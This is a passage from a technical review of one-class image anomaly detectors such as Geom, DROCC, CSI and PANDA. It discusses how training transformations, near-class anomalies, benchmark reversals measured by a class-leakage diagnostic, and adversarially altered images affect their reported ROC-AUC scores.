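Flips probably cause much of the harm. If half of the normal photographs are already mirrored, Geom's network can't distinguish them from images that Geom mirrored, so half of its training task becomes guesswork. Rotations of up to 30 degrees are less harmful in principle, because an upright airplane then lies between −30 and +30 degrees, while one that Geom has turned by 90 degrees lies between 60 and 120. But the gap between these ranges is only 30 degrees, and the network has to learn what an airplane looks like at every angle in each range.

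DROCC's training doesn't involve orientation. For DROCC, the alterations only make the normal class more varied and therefore harder to sample well.

The DROCC paper's test favors its own method, because it removes information that Geom relies on and leaves DROCC's assumptions largely intact. Random brightness changes might have been harder on DROCC, since a moderate change can move a photograph by DROCC's whole recommended radius. DROCC also leads by only 2.5 points on the altered images, less than the gap between its published CIFAR-10 figure and either re-run. Although the experiment is good evidence that Geom depends on orientation, it only weakly supports the claim that DROCC is the better detector.

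Goyal and colleagues compared only Geom and DROCC, but CSI's performance would probably fall less than Geom's did. CSI trains its network to ignore mirroring, so mirroring the photographs shouldn't affect it much. It relies on 90-degree rotations, but these should remain recognisable after a tilt of 30 degrees.

Objects with no upright position are a more serious problem for CSI, as the texture experiment showed. *Fake It Till You Make It* (Mirzaei, Salehi and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar failure on microscope images of white blood cells, which look much the same at any angle. With one cell type as the normal class and the others as anomalies, CSI's ROC-AUC was 50.4%, about the same as chance. PANDA, which starts from pretrained features, reached 87.4%.

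Rotation may not be the only cause. In the same paper, CSI scored 52.4% on a small dataset of bird species, even though photographs of birds have a right way up. In both tests, a detector has to separate things that look very similar, and CSI has to learn to do this from scratch. Replacing rotation with noise, which worked on the textures, and running CSI on the cells would help distinguish between the explanations.

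### Transformations that suit the anomalies

In *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022) argue that self-supervised detectors succeed when the transformations used in training resemble the anomalies in the test. They ran three kinds of detector on 420 tasks. In 60 of these, they made the anomalies by flipping normal images, inverting their colours or erasing a patch from each. In the other 360, one class was normal and another was the anomaly.

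The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for a detector that, like Geom, predicts which transformation was applied to an image. Each column is a different kind of anomaly.

| Transformation used in training | Erased patch | Flipped | Inverted colours | Another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasing a patch | 79.7 | 50.3 | 50.8 | 50.5 |
| Flipping | 63.9 | 95.9 | 83.6 | 78.0 |
| Inverting colours | 64.5 | 71.7 | 99.4 | 75.3 |
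| Geom's combination | 76.0 | 94.4 | 88.1 | 86.3 |

A detector does best on each kind of artificial anomaly when it is trained on the same alteration, which Yoo and colleagues concede may look obvious. A network trained on erased patches is close to chance on every other kind, and in other experiments a poorly matched transformation made a detector worse than using none. The strength of the alteration also matters. When the erased patches in the test were about a fifth of the image's width, training with small patches improved detection, but training with patches wider than about 60% of the image made it worse.

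For anomalies from another class, flips and rotations worked best overall, while blurring and colour changes made detection worse. This supports the usual choices for CIFAR-10. But even a transformation that improves average detection can make some anomalies harder to detect. Yoo and colleagues used airplanes as the normal class to compare Deep SVDD with DeepSAD, a variant that also pushes rotated airplanes away from the centre. DeepSAD was better on average and on birds, frogs and deer, but worse on automobiles and trucks, which Deep SVDD already detected easily. They attribute this to the sky that remains around a rotated airplane, which makes training concentrate on anomalies with sky and neglect those with a road.

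Sohn and colleagues worried that a good rotation predictor might also succeed on anomalies, and this concern applies especially to pretrained networks. An appendix to *PANDA* explains that if general features, common to many kinds of object, are enough to work out which way up an image is, the specific features of the normal class add little. Starting a rotation predictor from pretrained features can therefore make it better at predicting rotations but worse at detecting anomalies.

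Yoo and colleagues accuse researchers of "cherry-picking" transformations to suit the test, sometimes choosing a different one for each dataset. The charge applies only partly to CSI, whose designers could choose rotation using normal images alone. But rotation was already known from Geom to work on one-class CIFAR-10, so they chose it with some knowledge of how it performs on the test.

CSI selects transformations by their OOD-ness, which measures how far they move images from the normal class and does not depend on what the anomalies are. This is unavoidable when the anomalies are unknown in advance, but the selected transformation may not resemble them. Scratches and dents on a manufactured part, for example, have little in common with turning the part upside down. On MVTec-AD, a dataset of industrial defects, Mirzae and colleagues list CSI at 63.6% and PatchCore, which compares small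 patches of an image using pretrained features, at 99.6%. On CIFAR-10 the order is reversed, with CSI at 94.3% and PatchCore at 67.2%.

Some later work tries to choose the transformation without labelled anomalies. *DSV*, by Yoo and others, estimates how well a transformation matches the anomalies from how the normal, transformed and test images are arranged in feature space. It selected better detectors than a range of other rules on 21 tasks. *Self-Tuning Self-Supervised Image Anomaly Detection* (2023) adjusts the transformation's settings using unlabelled data that include anomalies. People who run detectors often have such data because they can save every incoming image. But a detector tuned this way is no longer strictly one-class, and it may do worse on new kinds of anomaly.

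### Anomalies that resemble the normal class

The one-versus-rest test mixes easy anomalies with hard ones. For example, a cat detector has to reject ships and trucks as well as dogs. Mirzae and colleagues kept one CIFAR-10 class as normal and took anomalies only from the most similar CIFAR-100 class.

They found that class in two ways. First, they trained an ordinary classifier on the CIFAR-100 classes, ran it on photographs of the normal class and took the class it favoured, which for cats was leopards. Second, they tested a detector against all 100 classes and took the one with the lowest ROC-AUC, which for CSI trained on cats was foxes. In a further test, the anomalies were imitations of the normal class, made by an image generator whose training they had stopped early.

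| Method | Standard CIFAR-10 | Closest class, by classifier | Worst class for the method | Generated imitations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geom | 86.0 | 72.8 | 62.6 | 60.5 |
| Rotation and shift prediction | 90.1 | 72.6 | 63.1 | 64.5 |
| CSI | 94.3 | 84.3 | 76.1 | 87.4 |
| DN2 | 92.5 | 74.1 | 58.5 | 61.7 |
| PANDA | 96.2 | 83.2 | 76.8 | 57.7 |

CSI's score drops 10 points, to 84.3%, when a separate classifier picks the anomaly, and 18 points, to 76.1%, when the anomaly is the one CSI detects worst. The 84.3% is the fairer figure because every method is tested on the same anomalies. The 76.1% understates CSI's performance because it is the lowest of 100 test results, a selection bias like the one that inflates scores when the best checkpoint is picked. Each CIFAR-100 class has only 100 test images, so chance alone can move a single result by 2 or 3 points.

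CSI's lowest class score is 57.5%, for trucks against pickup trucks. Some of these failures result from how the labellers defined the classes. CIFAR-10's truck class contains only big trucks, so a pickup counts as an anomaly, but accepting one is an understandable mistake. CSI's score of 65.0% when trained on cats and tested against foxes is a clearer failure.

CSI scores lower on these tests, but they strengthen the case for it over other self-supervised methods. Its lead over rotation and shift prediction grows from 4.2 points on the standard test to 11.7 on the classes chosen by the classifier. Tack and colleagues saw the same pattern when they trained on all of CIFAR-10. CSI's lead was 2 points when the anomalies were photographs of house numbers, 6.9 when they were CIFAR-100 images and 11.2 when they were blends of CIFAR-10 images.

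PANDA beats CSI on the standard test, but its lead disappears on near anomalies, and it scores almost 30 points lower than CSI on the generated images. Perhaps features pretrained on real photographs aren't very sensitive to the flaws that distinguish generated images from real ones.

CSI also did poorly on two datasets whose classes are naturally similar, scoring 64.6% on types of aircraft and 66.5% on models of car. It scored 91.5% on photographs of different kinds of weather, 10 points higher than PANDA.

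Mirzae and colleagues' detector fine-tunes a pretrained network to reject generated imitations of real images. Like DROCC, it trains on artificial anomalies, but these look like slightly wrong photographs instead of noisy ones. It scored 92.8% on the classes chosen by the classifier and 90.0% on its worst classes. Its score also depends on when the generator's training stops, because a fully trained generator produces images too close to real ones. Training the generator for too long lowered the score on the worst classes from 90.0% to 68.2%.

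### Anomalies that score as more normal than normal images

The near-anomaly table in *Fake It Till You Make It* gives Deep SVDD a mean of 50.0% against its worst classes, but the ten individual results range from 17.2% to 34.0% and average 25.0%. The mean may have been raised to 50% so that no detector would count as worse than chance. The individual results are well below chance, though. For eight of the ten normal classes, the worst anomalies were photographs of plains, which Deep SVDD consistently rated as more normal than the class it had trained on.

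Ascárate, Lebrat and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Test*, study reversals of this kind. They use the opposite of the one-versus-rest split, treating nine classes together as normal and the remaining class as the anomaly. They argue that this test makes sense only if the held-out class lies apart from the other nine, and propose a way to check this before testing any detector.

Their diagnostic, neighbourhood class leakage, looks at the $k$ nearest neighbours of each image $i$ and counts how many belong to a different class:

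$$\ell_k(i) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \mathcal{N}_k(i)} \mathbf{1}[y_j \neq y_i]$$

Here $\mathcal{N}_k(i)$ is the set of neighbours and $y_i$ is the class of image $i$. If the ten nearest neighbours of a dog image are three dogs, four cats and three deer, its leakage is 0.7. The dataset's leakage is the average over all its images. It is 0 if every image has neighbours only from its own class, and about 0.9 if ten equally large classes are mixed at random. The labels are needed only for this check and for scoring the test.

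Ascárate and colleagues identified neighbours by comparing raw pixels and, separately, features from an autoencoder, a network that compresses images and reconstructs them. They then ran three simple detectors, one based on distance, one on isolation and one on local density. The table shows their average results. "Reversed" is the share of held-out classes with a ROC-AUC below 50%. "Instability" is the share that don't fall on the more common side of 50%, with results within a small margin of 50% counted as on neither side.

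| Dataset | Measured on | Leakage | Reversed | Instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | Pixels | 0.24 | 3% | 10% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Features | 0.23 | 23% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | Pixels | 0.76 | 43% | 50% |
| CIFAR-10 | Features | 0.79 | 50% | 50% |
| Imagenette | Pixels | 0.78 | 43% | 63% |
| Imagenette | Features | 0.84 | 50% | 63% |

On CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, nearly half of the held-out classes scored as more normal than the normal images. Reversing the scores would improve detection of those classes but worsen it for the others. A user can't choose the direction for each case without knowing what the anomaly is.

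The diagnostic separates the two difficult datasets from the easy one, but the six rows fall into two clusters, so they can't show much more than that. It fails within Fashion-MNIST, where the features have slightly lower leakage than the pixels but several times as many reversals.

An average over classes can hide this problem. If a detector scores 70% on half of the classes and 40% on the other half, it is worse than chance on half of them, but the mean of 55% makes it look slightly useful on all of them. Reversals can also happen when a single class is normal, as the nearest-neighbour baseline in the DROCC paper does on automobiles and trucks, where it scores below chance.

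These results don't show that CSI's or DROCC's averages are meaningless. Ascárate and colleagues tested neither method, and a mixture of nine classes is more likely to surround an anomaly than a single class is. Leakage also depends on the features, and should be much lower for a network that groups photographs by content than for raw pixels. CSI's lowest class result on the standard test is 86.4%, and it stays above 50% even against its worst CIFAR-100 classes. DROCC's class results are lower, and a table of all 90 pairs of normal and anomalous classes would show whether any are reversed.

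### Deliberately altered images

None of these tests uses anomalies designed to fool the detector. An attacker can search for small pixel changes to a cat photograph that raise its "dog" score, much as DROCC searches for difficult training examples.

A simplified detector shows why small changes to an image can be enough to fool it. Suppose the score adds up an image's 3,072 colour values, each multiplied by +1 or −1, and the values vary independently with a standard deviation of 1. The scores of normal images then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{3072}$, or about 55. Random noise of 0.05 per value mostly cancels out and moves the score by about 3. An attacker can instead change every value by 0.05 so that all the changes push the score the same way, which moves it by 154, or 2.8 standard deviations. On CIFAR-10, a change of 0.05 standard deviations in a colour value is about 3 steps on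 the brightness scale from 0 to 255, which is very hard to see.

If the scores of normal images and anomalies follow bell curves of equal width, a ROC-AUC of 94.3% means that the curves are about 2.2 standard deviations apart. Raising every anomaly's score by 2.8 standard deviations reduces the ROC-AUC to about 35%, well below the 50% expected by chance. This example illustrates the mechanism but doesn't estimate how far the ROC-AUC of CSI or DROCC would fall, because real pixels aren't independent and real networks are more complex.

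The "robust" in DROCC's name refers to resisting collapse, and its training does not necessarily protect it against altered images. Goyal and colleagues describe that training as similar to adversarial training, a standard defence, but the two methods attach opposite labels to the altered images. Adversarial training finds the small change to a photograph of a dog that is most likely to fool the network, and teaches the network that the result is still a dog. DROCC finds a similar change and teaches the network that the result is an anomaly.

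DROCC's training may therefore make false alarms easier to cause. For automobiles, the radius of 8 corresponds to a change of about 9 brightness steps per value. Altering a normal photograph by that much in the right direction produces the kind of image that DROCC has learned to reject.

DROCC also offers little protection against anomalies altered to pass as normal. It generates its training examples around photographs of the normal class, so a dog detector is never trained to give altered cats low scores. DROCC's search for these examples may remove some misleadingly high scores close to the dog photographs, but a cat image with small changes is still far from them. A test of DROCC's protection would have to attack normal images and anomalies separately, limit the size of the changes to a stated amount, and search for changes that fool the finished network.
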